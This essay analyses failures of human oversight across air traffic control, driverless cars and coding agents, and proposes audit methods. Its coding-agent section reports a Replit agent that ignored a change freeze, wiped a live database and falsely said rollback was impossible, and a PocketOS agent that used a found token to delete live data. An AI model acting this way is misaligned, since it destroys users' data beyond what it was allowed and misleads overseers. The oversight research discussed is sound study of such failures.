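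NATS had another failure on 30 July 2025, when a radar problem at its Swanwick control centre led to more than 150 cancelled flights. NATS said the problem was reported at 4:05 pm and the system was fully working by 5:10 pm, according to AP's *UK authorities and airlines demand answers from air traffic control operator*. This time the backup worked, and engineers switched to it quickly while controllers reduced traffic, a NATS spokesperson said in Newswav's *air traffic control glitch was caused by radar problem* (2025). The CAA took the response as evidence of progress since 2023, but this fault was a much easier test than one that stops both the main system and the backup, and the response does not show whether NATS would now call a manufacturer in time.

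Travel Radar reports that there has since been a third major failure, which lasted four hours. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, ruled out a cyberattack, said she believed the failure had been avoidable, and ordered an independent investigation into its cause. Whatever the cause, a four-hour outage is reason to doubt that NATS can now recover quickly from every serious fault.

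## Coding agents that deleted live data: approvals that did not protect

NATS's software shut itself down when it could not interpret a flight plan. Two coding agents that ran into problems, in July 2025 and April 2026, instead carried on, and each deleted a company's live database. Written rules prohibited both agents from acting without permission.

*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes an agent as software that uses a language model to plan a series of actions and carries them out itself through other programs. A coding agent works in a loop. The model generates a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates the next command. Some commands go to other companies' servers, which require a *credential*, such as a password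 or a token (a long string of characters that a program sends in place of a password). The server checks whether the token is valid and what it permits, but cannot check why the request was made or whether a person or an agent made it.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. He was making an app on Replit, where users describe what they want and an agent writes the code. He had declared a freeze on changes, and the project's instruction file read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tianzhou (2026) in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

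At 4:26 one morning, nine days into the project, some of the agent's database queries returned nothing. The agent then ran `npm run db:push`, a command that makes a database's structure match the one in the app's code. The command deleted every table, including the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It could do this because the development and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised.

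The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to his posts reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature. Lemkin lost no revenue, because the app was not yet in commercial use, but he might have lost the data if he had believed the agent.

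Press reports emphasized the agent's apology, which said that it had panicked and had "destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025), though Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. An agent's explanation is text generated after the event at a user's request, so it is poor evidence of what caused the command. Tianzhou, who sells database-control software, recommends relying on a log that the database itself writes.

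Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Within days the company began giving each app separate development and live databases, initially in beta, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. It also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

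Replit now says that the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the database's structure still reach the live version when the user publishes the app. Replit flags those that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. A user who renames a table and does not confirm the rename at this point will lose the data in it. Protecting live data therefore still depends partly on the user's approval, but Replit requests it once per release, with a list of the changes.

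### PocketOS, April 2026

The best-documented comparable case of 2026 is the deletion of live data at PocketOS, which both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, have described. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing. Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent came across a credential that did not match, searched for another and found a token in an unrelated file. It used this token to send Railway a command to delete a *volume*, the unit of storage that held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

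Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest backup he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental offices had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the offices reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

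Railway recovered all the data, but by then Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But these limits mostly concern where a token works, and Crane wanted limits on what it could do. A token for managing the live site's domains could presumably still have deleted the live site's data.

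Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but deletion requests that programs sent directly took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced the same delay for both.

### Why written rules did not stop the commands

Nobody could have intervened during those nine seconds. People could intervene earlier, when they decided which databases and credentials the agent could access, and later, by restoring the data. They could also have stopped the command if a separate program had held it until a person approved it. In both incidents, only the agent's instructions required that approval.

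An instruction is part of the text from which the model generates its next command. It makes some commands less likely, but the task, the error messages and the rest of the text also affect what the model generates. A permission, by contrast, is enforced by a separate program that checks each request against a list of what the credential allows and refuses anything else, whatever the model has generated.

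Instructions can also fail to cover a harmful action. The rule that PocketOS's agent later quoted prohibited destructive "git commands", which are commands to the system that stores the history of a project's code. Deleting a volume is far more destructive, but it is not a git command. People who write such rules have to predict the rare case, whereas a credential that works only in staging blocks every change to the live system, including those that nobody predicted.

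Better instructions still help. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, found that agents chose safer routes much more often when their instructions explained why an action would cause an outage than when they simply prohibited it. If agents attempt fewer harmful actions, permissions have to block them less often. But a company cannot judge from an agent's good behavior how much damage its next bad attempt could do, because that depends on the agent's credentials.

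### What people do with approval prompts

Many coding agents can show each command to the user and wait for a yes or no before running it. The user has unlimited time to answer, so the protection depends on whether the user reads the prompts.

Anthropic has published detailed figures for its agent, Claude Code. The newest are in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Blockchain.News reported others from the company's February 2026 study.

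| What users did | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a request to run a command | 3% of requests | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Rejected a plan the agent proposed | 39% of plans | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Had at some time turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Started with prompts turned off | 25% of interactive sessions | Anthropic, August 2026 |
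| Let every action through automatically | About 20% of sessions for new users, over 40% by their 750th session | Blockchain.News, February 2026 |
| Interrupted the agent | About 5% of turns for new users, 9% for experienced ones | Blockchain.News, February 2026 |

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that reviewers were careless. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Plans are also easier to object to than commands, since a user may simply prefer a different design.

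Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This is a *planted test case*, an artificial failure put into an overseer's normal work to measure whether the overseer catches it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts, a steeper fall than among Mackworth's observers watching their dial.

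An automated check, a second program that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 that the check let through, or about one in twenty. If Anthropic had used both, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so the 13.6% probably understates what developers would catch in their own live systems. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent can work without interruption. Its comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their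 own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Amazon's argument, and 67 minutes an hour

Amazon reached a similar conclusion from experience with alarms. In June 2026, The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* reported Brandwine's view that repeated approval suffers from the *normalization of deviance*, in which people take shortcuts, nothing bad happens, and the shortcuts become normal. He gave the example of hospital staff who run to every alarm on their first day and eventually stop responding. He argued that people who approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one.

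Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers will run more of them if nobody has to approve each step, but still thinks Brandwine is right about people. AWS's written guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is more moderate than the headlines. It says that reviewing every action "produces rubber-stamp approvals" and that reviewing none gives the agent unlimited freedom. AWS recommends pausing only for high-risk operations, with enough information for the reviewer, a time limit, a substitute if the reviewer is unavailable, and a record of who approved what.

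Reviewers get tired, but even an alert reviewer can fall behind. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions an hour and a person needs ten seconds to read each one. Reading an hour's worth of actions would take about 67 minutes.

400 × 10 seconds = 4,000 seconds ≈ 67 minutes

Reviewing each action before approving it would take a person 67 minutes of uninterrupted attention every hour, so either the agent waits or the person reads faster. Someone who can spare 20 minutes an hour has three seconds per action. They would also pass their fiftieth prompt within eight minutes, and after that point Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands.

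If 1 action in 50 touches live data or cannot be undone, and the agent stops only for those, the person would see eight requests an hour. They could spend two minutes on each, twelve times as long as before, for a total of 16 minutes. This works only if someone has correctly identified which actions need approval.

### Sorting actions by what they can damage

An action is *reversible* if someone can restore the previous state completely within a known time. Its *reach* is the set of systems and people it can affect. A company could use these two properties to decide how much approval each action needs, for example like this:

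| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in a test copy | Yes, from the project's history | The agent's workspace | Run without a prompt |
| Add a column to a live table | Usually | All users of the app | One approval, with a list of changes |
| Delete a live database | Until the delay or the backups expire | All customers | Second approver and a 48-hour delay |
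| Send customer data to an outside address | No | People outside the company | Block; a person must do it by hand |

A command's name is not enough to classify it as safe or dangerous. `npm run db:push` is routine on a test database but disastrous on a live one. A Railway volume deleted through the website could be restored but, as far as the customer could tell, one deleted through a direct request could not. Software that classifies commands therefore has to take into account which system a command will reach and how that system is protected. Tianzhou adds that monitoring network connections alone cannot distinguish a harmless query from a deletion, so the software has to read the database command itself.

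This takes engineering work, and someone has to update the categories whenever the system changes. A wrong category is worse than a missed prompt because it lets through every action of that type. Unclassified actions should therefore wait for approval, even though this will cause unnecessary prompts at first.

### Limiting the damage

Separate credentials for test and live systems would have prevented both deletions. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent could read a file containing a token for the live system. The separation works only if the agent cannot reach live credentials. Short-lived tokens help because one forgotten in a file will probably have expired. The company then has to maintain two environments, renew tokens, and find another way to do work that needs live data. Test data also lacks some of the oddities of live data, so some faults will appear only after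 release.

Delayed deletion gives people time to respond. PocketOS would have had 48 hours, and Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If nobody notices a deletion on a Friday evening, 48 hours may be too short. Replit allows seven days for a live database that a user removes. A delay also keeps data that the owner may have good reasons to delete, and it can confuse people. On Railway's forum, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon described sending the same deletion repeatedly because the volume was still on the list. The success message did not include the 48-hour delay. Delays also don't help when an agent has filled a table with wrong values, since no one has deleted anything.

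Backups cover that case if they go back far enough. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, live databases have 7 or 28 days of history, depending on the customer's plan, so an error that goes unnoticed for longer will be in every copy. A backup also has to survive whatever destroys the original. At PocketOS, one request deleted both the data and its backup, much as one flight plan stopped both of NATS's systems. The credential that can delete the data should therefore not be able to change or delete the backup.

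The time between backups limits how much data a company can lose. With daily copies, it can lose at most a day's bookings, whereas PocketOS was missing three months' until Railway recovered the rest. Independent backups take storage and staff time, because someone has to practise restoring them. Neither Lemkin nor Crane knew what they could recover until after the deletion, and both got the wrong impression at first.

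### Making the remaining approvals count

A company can require a second approver for irreversible actions. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, for example by text message or email. Typing "DELETE" into a box would not qualify if the agent can do it.

Two inattentive approvers are only a little better than one. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and their errors are independent, together they catch

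1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

The real figure would probably be lower, because each approver may assume that the other has checked. A second approver is useful when requests are rare and both people have time to examine them. A second approver also delays the work, and a company that cannot reach that person at night needs a substitute or has to wait until morning.

Approvers also need evidence that does not come from the agent. PocketOS's agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it had asked for permission to delete a staging volume to fix a credential, a sensible person might well have agreed. Railway's records could have shown that the volume held live data. A useful approval screen would show the name of the environment, the number of records affected and the age of the latest independent backup, all taken directly from the systems concerned. Engineers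 have to build such a screen for each type of action, which is practical for the few that need approval but not for all 400 an hour.

### The case for fewer prompts

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval of each action. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the check is an improvement for routine work, where most people were approving nearly everything or had turned the prompts off. The check still missed 11% of the planted commands, and Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its article gives no false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how much legitimate work the check blocks.

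Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that oversight of agents works badly but draw a different conclusion. They argue that developers have left nearly all of the oversight to users without giving them the means to do it, and that long use of automation also weakens the judgment an overseer needs. They want developers to treat the overseer's needs as being as important as the agent's abilities. Developers could still reduce the number of prompts if the people who answer the remaining ones keep practising the work, but without that practice, removing prompts would make Bainbridge's problem worse.

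In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) predicts that when agents deal with faults themselves and call a person only if they fail, the person may arrive after several failed repairs have made the fault worse. He adds that the agents may even keep making changes while people try to understand the earlier ones. Companies can prepare for this cheaply by giving the person on duty one control that suspends all of an agent's credentials. They have to test that control too, because an agent that stops halfway through restructuring a database can leave it in a condition that neither the old software nor the new can use.

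## What the incidents share, and whether more human intervention is the answer

In each of the seven incidents, a system handled a situation badly, and human help was missing, wrong, late or ineffective. The help failed at different steps.

| Incident | Trigger | Did the system recognise trouble? | Who heard of it | Step that failed | Time budget | Safe state | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
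| Uber, Tempe | Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 1.2 seconds before impact | The operator, 0.2 seconds before impact | Noticing | Two to four seconds | None; emergency braking held back | One death |
| Waymo, Austin | Stopped school bus | Yes, and it asked | One remote helper | Understanding, or reporting correctly | As long as the car waited | Standing still, which was safe | None; an illegal pass |
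| Waymo, San Francisco | Power cut | Yes, and many cars asked | Too few helpers | Reaching a free person | Very short in a junction | Standing still, which blocked roads | Traffic jams, a late ambulance |
| Kenwood High School | Crisp packet | No, it reported a gun | Fifteen people | The cancellation taking effect | 19 minutes | No police unless reviewers confirm | Armed police handcuffed a teenager |
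| NATS | Valid flight plan with a duplicate code | Yes, but it did not identify the plan | An engineer on site | Understanding, and reaching the manufacturer | About two hours | Shutdown, safe for aircraft | Over 700,000 passengers disrupted |
| Replit | Empty query results | No | Nobody until afterwards | Noticing | None before the deletion | None; the agent carried on | Live data lost, then restored |
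| PocketOS | Credential that did not match | An error, but not the danger | Nobody until afterwards | Noticing | Nine seconds for the deletion | None; the agent carried on | Over 30 hours without live data |

In the Austin, San Francisco and NATS incidents, the software registered its difficulty promptly, but the help that followed went wrong. These incidents count against the view that silent failure is the main problem.

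The people failed in different ways too. Vasquez was not watching the road, and nobody was watching the coding agents. The helper in Michigan was present but got it wrong. Baltimore County's reviewers were right, but the police came anyway. Waymo had too few helpers to handle a power cut, and NATS took four hours to call the one company that could read the logs.

Another person would probably have helped in Tempe, where Uber had recently removed one. At Kenwood, an extra person's intervention set off the harm when the principal's report to the school officer undid a correct one. In their framework, Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

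The rule "when in doubt, stop" also doesn't work everywhere. Waiting would have had almost no downside for the Waymo in Austin, but the same behaviour blocked junctions in San Francisco. NATS's shutdown kept aircraft safe but stranded passengers. The coding agents could have stopped without hurting anyone, but nothing outside the model made them do so.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort such failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures. Under this scheme, the Tempe crash involved workflow failures as well as an apparent failure of the person, because Uber's design notified the operator late and left too little time to react. They also argue that people who can only let a machine proceed or halt it are especially prone to fatigue and to trusting the machine too much, which fits the approval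 prompts of coding agents. In their view, repeated exchanges between person and machine could be safer but make it harder to establish who is responsible for the result.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that better arrangements would make human oversight work. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect.

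Organizations can easily satisfy laws that restrict solely automated decisions by having a person approve whatever the system decides. Some of these laws also let people request a human review afterwards, but by then the decision has already harmed them, and many lack the knowledge or means to ask.

Discretion gives people real power, and Green presents evidence that they often use it badly. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake by often overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. Many also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

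"Meaningful" oversight usually requires that overseers can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. The judges could already disagree with it. In the experiments Green cites, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and people still trusted the system too much even after training or explicit instructions to check it.

Green's other objection is that a nominal overseer makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

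The overseer can then take the blame, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's evidence on accuracy is stronger for some tasks than for others. An override is not necessarily an error, because a judge may know something the score omits, though Green doubts that people weigh such knowledge well. The reviewers at Kenwood easily recognised a false alarm. His point about legitimacy does not depend on accuracy, because perfect overseers would only make it easier to defend a surveillance system that he thinks no government should use.

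### Whether people and AI do better together

Whether a person improves on a machine is something experiments can measure. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

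Combinations of people and automated systems did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores are normally distributed, a g of −0.23 means the average combination scored at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores when working alone.

The average conceals a split. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain over both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

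| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

Most of those systems predate today's generative AI, but newer ones show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second comparison rests on far less evidence because only 171 of the results included the AI alone. AI agents found the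 papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which favours assigning certain cases entirely to people over having them check every output. The 2026 analysis also found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found no clear effect. These comparisons are exploratory, and a gain in average performance does not show that explanations help people catch rare errors.

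This limitation applies to the whole literature. A study that scores average accuracy counts a misclassified bird as one error, and would count a missed pedestrian as one error too. Oversight can lower average accuracy and still be worthwhile if

errors corrected × harm of each > errors added × harm of each

The overseers at the benefits agency in the opening example correct 70 wrong decisions a year and add 100. Leaving aside the cost of the staff, they do more good than harm if each error they correct is at least 1.43 times as bad as each one they add.

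The split in the 2024 results offers some support for human help in rare cases, where a system is most likely to do worse than a person. But the agency has to know which cases those are, because an overseer who reviews everything will mostly be checking decisions that the system makes better than a person would.

### Moving the effort earlier

If people are unreliable at the last moment, a developer could put the effort into design instead. Michael Santoro, who teaches business ethics, makes this case in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?* He imagines a dispatch system that sends too many police to minority neighbourhoods. Having staff override its recommendations doesn't fix the cause, which lies in the training data and in what the designers told the system to optimise. In another of his examples, responders pick out a suspicious white van by its route, timing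 and driving. He argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide people, designers can build them into the model.

The incidents mostly support him. The Volvo's own automatic braking would probably have saved Herzberg, isolating one flight plan would have kept NATS's system running, and a token limited to the test system would have protected PocketOS's data, all without anyone needing to be alert.

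Santoro's argument is weakest for the cases nobody foresees. Cues systematic enough to program tend to come from situations people have met before. Even foresight may not be enough, since NATS had written a rule for duplicate waypoints and its supplier left part of it out. Santoro still wants managers to watch results for unintended consequences, so he is arguing about where most of the effort should go.

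### Layers and institutions

Defenders of oversight can reply that sensible designs don't rely on it alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human review as one safeguard alongside automated checks, limited permissions and independent authorisation. These other safeguards reduce the number of decisions reviewers face, giving them time for the important ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) varies the human role with the stakes. People approve the system, monitor its daily operation and review its overall results, but decide individual cases only above a certain value or where vulnerable people are involved.

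This is sound but incomplete, because a layer can be present and contribute almost nothing. Anthropic's human testers, for example, would have added almost nothing to its automated check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore proposes judging oversight by what overseers detect, how well and how fast they intervene, how heavy their workload is, and whether the system recovers. The presence of an approval button doesn't show how oversight performs on any of these measures.

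Green instead proposes examining the institution before it starts using the system. An agency would have to justify in writing its plan to use an algorithm for the decision. If it planned to rely on human overseers, it would have to show by experiment that they can do the job, testing members of the public first and then the staff concerned. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

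Such a review would probably not have found a missing check in code from NATS's supplier, but reviewers could have asked how NATS's staff would cope without the software, or why Uber needed only one person in each car. A review would also take months, which may be reasonable for a benefits system but is impractical for each task a developer gives a coding agent.

Approval at the start is not enough either, because organisations change. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns of "fictional human oversight", in which an organisation still formally has overseers but has lost the ability to question or stop the system. Each satisfactory use encourages people to rely on the system more, and severe failures may be too rare to correct that reliance. The paper offers this as a framework and does not measure how common the problem is, but Vasquez's case fits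 it well.

### When people did help

The best evidence against dismissing all human overseers comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a risk score computed from hundreds of pieces of administrative data. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what happened when the software miscalculated families' previous contact with child welfare, which made some of the scores wrong.

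According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the workers used their experience and other information to select some cases for investigation despite low scores. They could look up the correct history themselves and had the authority to act on it. Green acknowledges that staff there overrode many errors, but contrasts this with other research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse.

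The hotline workers had information that did not come from the system they were checking, which many overseers lack. The finding therefore supports giving overseers independent records, but it offers little support for adding people who see only what the system shows them.

### The successes nobody investigates

We cannot tell from the seven incidents how often human intervention works, because people investigate failures. Congress created the NTSB to investigate transport accidents, and the NATS review took place because flights stopped. On an ordinary day, NATS staff correct the few flight plans the software rejects, and nobody commissions a report on those corrections.

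Useful human help tends to be recorded incidentally. In Santa Monica in 2026, a Waymo struck a student, who had minor injuries. A remote helper called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. We know this because the NTSB investigated the collision.

Such a record can make excellent and mediocre overseers look nearly the same. Suppose overseers face 1,000 dangerous cases and stop 950 of them. If investigators examine 40% of the failures but only one success in 1,000, they will study 20 failures and about one success, so about 95% of the cases on file will be failures. If the overseers had stopped only 500, failures would make up more than 99% of the file.

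Some failures also go unrecorded. A family that wrongly loses a benefit and never appeals will not appear in any incident report. Investigators could reconstruct the Austin error, which did no physical harm, because the school bus carried cameras. The records that do exist vary in quality. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot itself.

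The incidents can establish how a particular arrangement fails. One death is enough to show that an alert 0.2 seconds before impact is useless, even if many good interventions went unrecorded. Deciding whether remote helpers prevent more harm than they cause requires knowing how many requests they answer, how many answers are wrong, and how often a right answer averts a crash. Waymo could count at least the first two, but it has withheld the number of requests.

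## Auditing the design through documents, hazard analysis and records

An auditor is someone outside the team that built or runs a system who checks whether people can actually intervene in it. An auditor with a right to see a company's records can request the kind of figures that Waymo withheld from a senator, and can do so before anyone is hurt. Auditors do much of this work at a desk before testing the overseers themselves, because they can't design a good test without knowing which failures a person is supposed to catch.

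### What to ask for, and in what order

At the benefits agency in the opening example, an auditor could request six things. The order matters because the auditor needs each answer to judge the next.

1. The intended use, meaning the task, place, users and conditions for which someone approved the system. If the agency approved its software for employees with regular wages, every claim from a self-employed person falls outside it.
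2. The list of failures that need a person, with a time budget for each.
3. Roles and authority: who acts on each failure, who stands in for them, and what they may do without permission.
4. The interfaces, which the auditor should see in use and not only in screenshots.
5. Staffing at each hour, compared with the busiest hour as well as the average one.
6. The logs, which show how far the other five answers match what happens.

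Documents could have revealed some of the failures in the earlier incidents. A list of possible failures for Uber's test car would have shown that the operator was the only protection against hitting a pedestrian who crossed away from a crosswalk. NATS's staffing figures would have shown how few flight plans people could enter by hand.

Documents can also misstate how much authority overseers have in practice. The EDPS describes an algorithm that sorted Polish jobseekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Job centre advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. An auditor who read only the job description would have missed this, which is a reason to interview overseers without their managers present.

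Overseers who are free to override an AI system may still put their employer first. In a European Commission Joint Research Centre study of 1,400 professionals, also described by the EDPS, people making hiring and lending decisions were no more likely to follow the system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

### A template for writing the arrangement down

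Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording most of this. Its three parts cover the task, the oversight of that task, and the process by which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The table condenses their example of software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews.

| Part | Component | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Goal | Judge how well applicants fit the job |
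| Task | AI system | Transcribes answers and scores fit from 0 to 100%; does worse with poor sound, especially if English is not the applicant's first language |
| Task | People | A hiring manager decides whom to invite and can ignore the score |
| Task | Organisation | The manager is responsible for doing this quickly |
| Oversight | Goal | Find inaccurate or discriminatory scores |
| Oversight | Technology | Warnings about sound and transcription errors; a dashboard of fairness measures |
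| Oversight | People | The hiring manager, a technician and compliance officers |
| Oversight | Organisation | Each reports problems to the others |
| Process | Intervention | The manager ignores a score; the technician or a compliance officer stops the software |

Users can complete the oversight and process parts up to three times: for individual cases as they happen, for patterns over weeks or months, and for compliance with laws and contracts. One person can appear in several places. The hiring manager, for example, both uses the score and oversees it, which is a weakness if checking each applicant slows the work.

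Gaube and colleagues tried the template in four domains. In hiring, writing down roles and decision thresholds showed that it could become unclear which of two formally designated overseers was responsible. The completed example suggests how this could happen. Both the technician and the compliance officers can stop the software at their own discretion, but the example gives no error rate at which either must act, so each could reasonably wait for the other.

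The air traffic control example lists heavy workload and a similar risk, unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors. In automated insulin delivery, the main overseer is the patient, who may be asleep while the pump adjusts the dose. A faulty glucose sensor can give the pump false readings and also disable the alarm that should wake the patient, so a finger-prick test provides a valuable separate check. In the fourth domain, reading head scans, the risks include incomplete logs and averages that hide medically important errors.

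The team that wrote the template ran this test to see whether people could use it. The test does not show that completing the template prevents harm. Gaube and colleagues also found that detailed answers required people who knew the task, the technology and AI governance, so an auditor should be wary of a template that one compliance officer filled in alone.

### STPA: how a permission can be unsafe

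The template has spaces for risks but no method for finding them. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) provides a method, and its users look for unsafe actions as well as broken parts. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, illustrate the difference with an example of rental cars on ferries in Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Although no part of any car had failed, the cars disabled themselves when the ferries moved, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks arrived.

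An analysis has four steps. Here they are for a single action, a remote helper's permission for a driverless car to proceed.

**Step 1: define losses and hazards.** Suppose the losses to prevent are injuries and delays to emergency vehicles. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Two are enough for this example:

- H1: the car drives into or past a place where people may step in front of it.
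- H2: the car stands where it blocks traffic.

"The helper is distracted" would be a cause of a hazard, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others.

**The second step is to draw who controls what.** The helper sends permission to the car's software, which controls the car. Video and the car's question go back to the helper. The company controls the helper through training, staffing and performance scores. Such a drawing would also show the problem in hiring, where two people control the same software side by side. Leveson and Thomas note that parallel controllers can act quickly, but each may make assumptions about what the other will do. A chain of command makes responsibilities clearer but slows the response.

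**Step 3: find the unsafe versions of the action.** There are four kinds.

| How the permission is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car waits at a dark traffic light and no helper answers | H2 |
| Wrongly given | A school bus is picking up pupils with its signals on | H1 |
| Mistimed | The road was clear when the helper looked, but a child has stepped out before the car moves | H1 |
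| Wrong duration | Permission to drive through roadworks still applies after a worker turns the sign to "stop" | H1 |

Waymo's cars lacked permission in San Francisco and wrongly received it in Austin. Duration matters only for a continuing action, so a single "go" cannot last too long. If the company used separate "go" and "stop" commands, the error in the roadworks example would be a late "stop". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that errors of timing and duration may be especially hard to overcome when AI systems and the people controlling them act at different speeds.

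Analysts write each entry as a sentence with five parts: who acts, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. The entry for Austin would be "The remote helper gives permission to proceed while a school bus is loading pupils with its signals on (H1)." The context must be the true situation. A phrase such as "while the helper believes the signals are off" describes a possible cause, which belongs in the next step. Analysts list an unsafe action even when there is a safeguard against it, such as the car's ability to reject a helper's advice, because the safeguard may not work.

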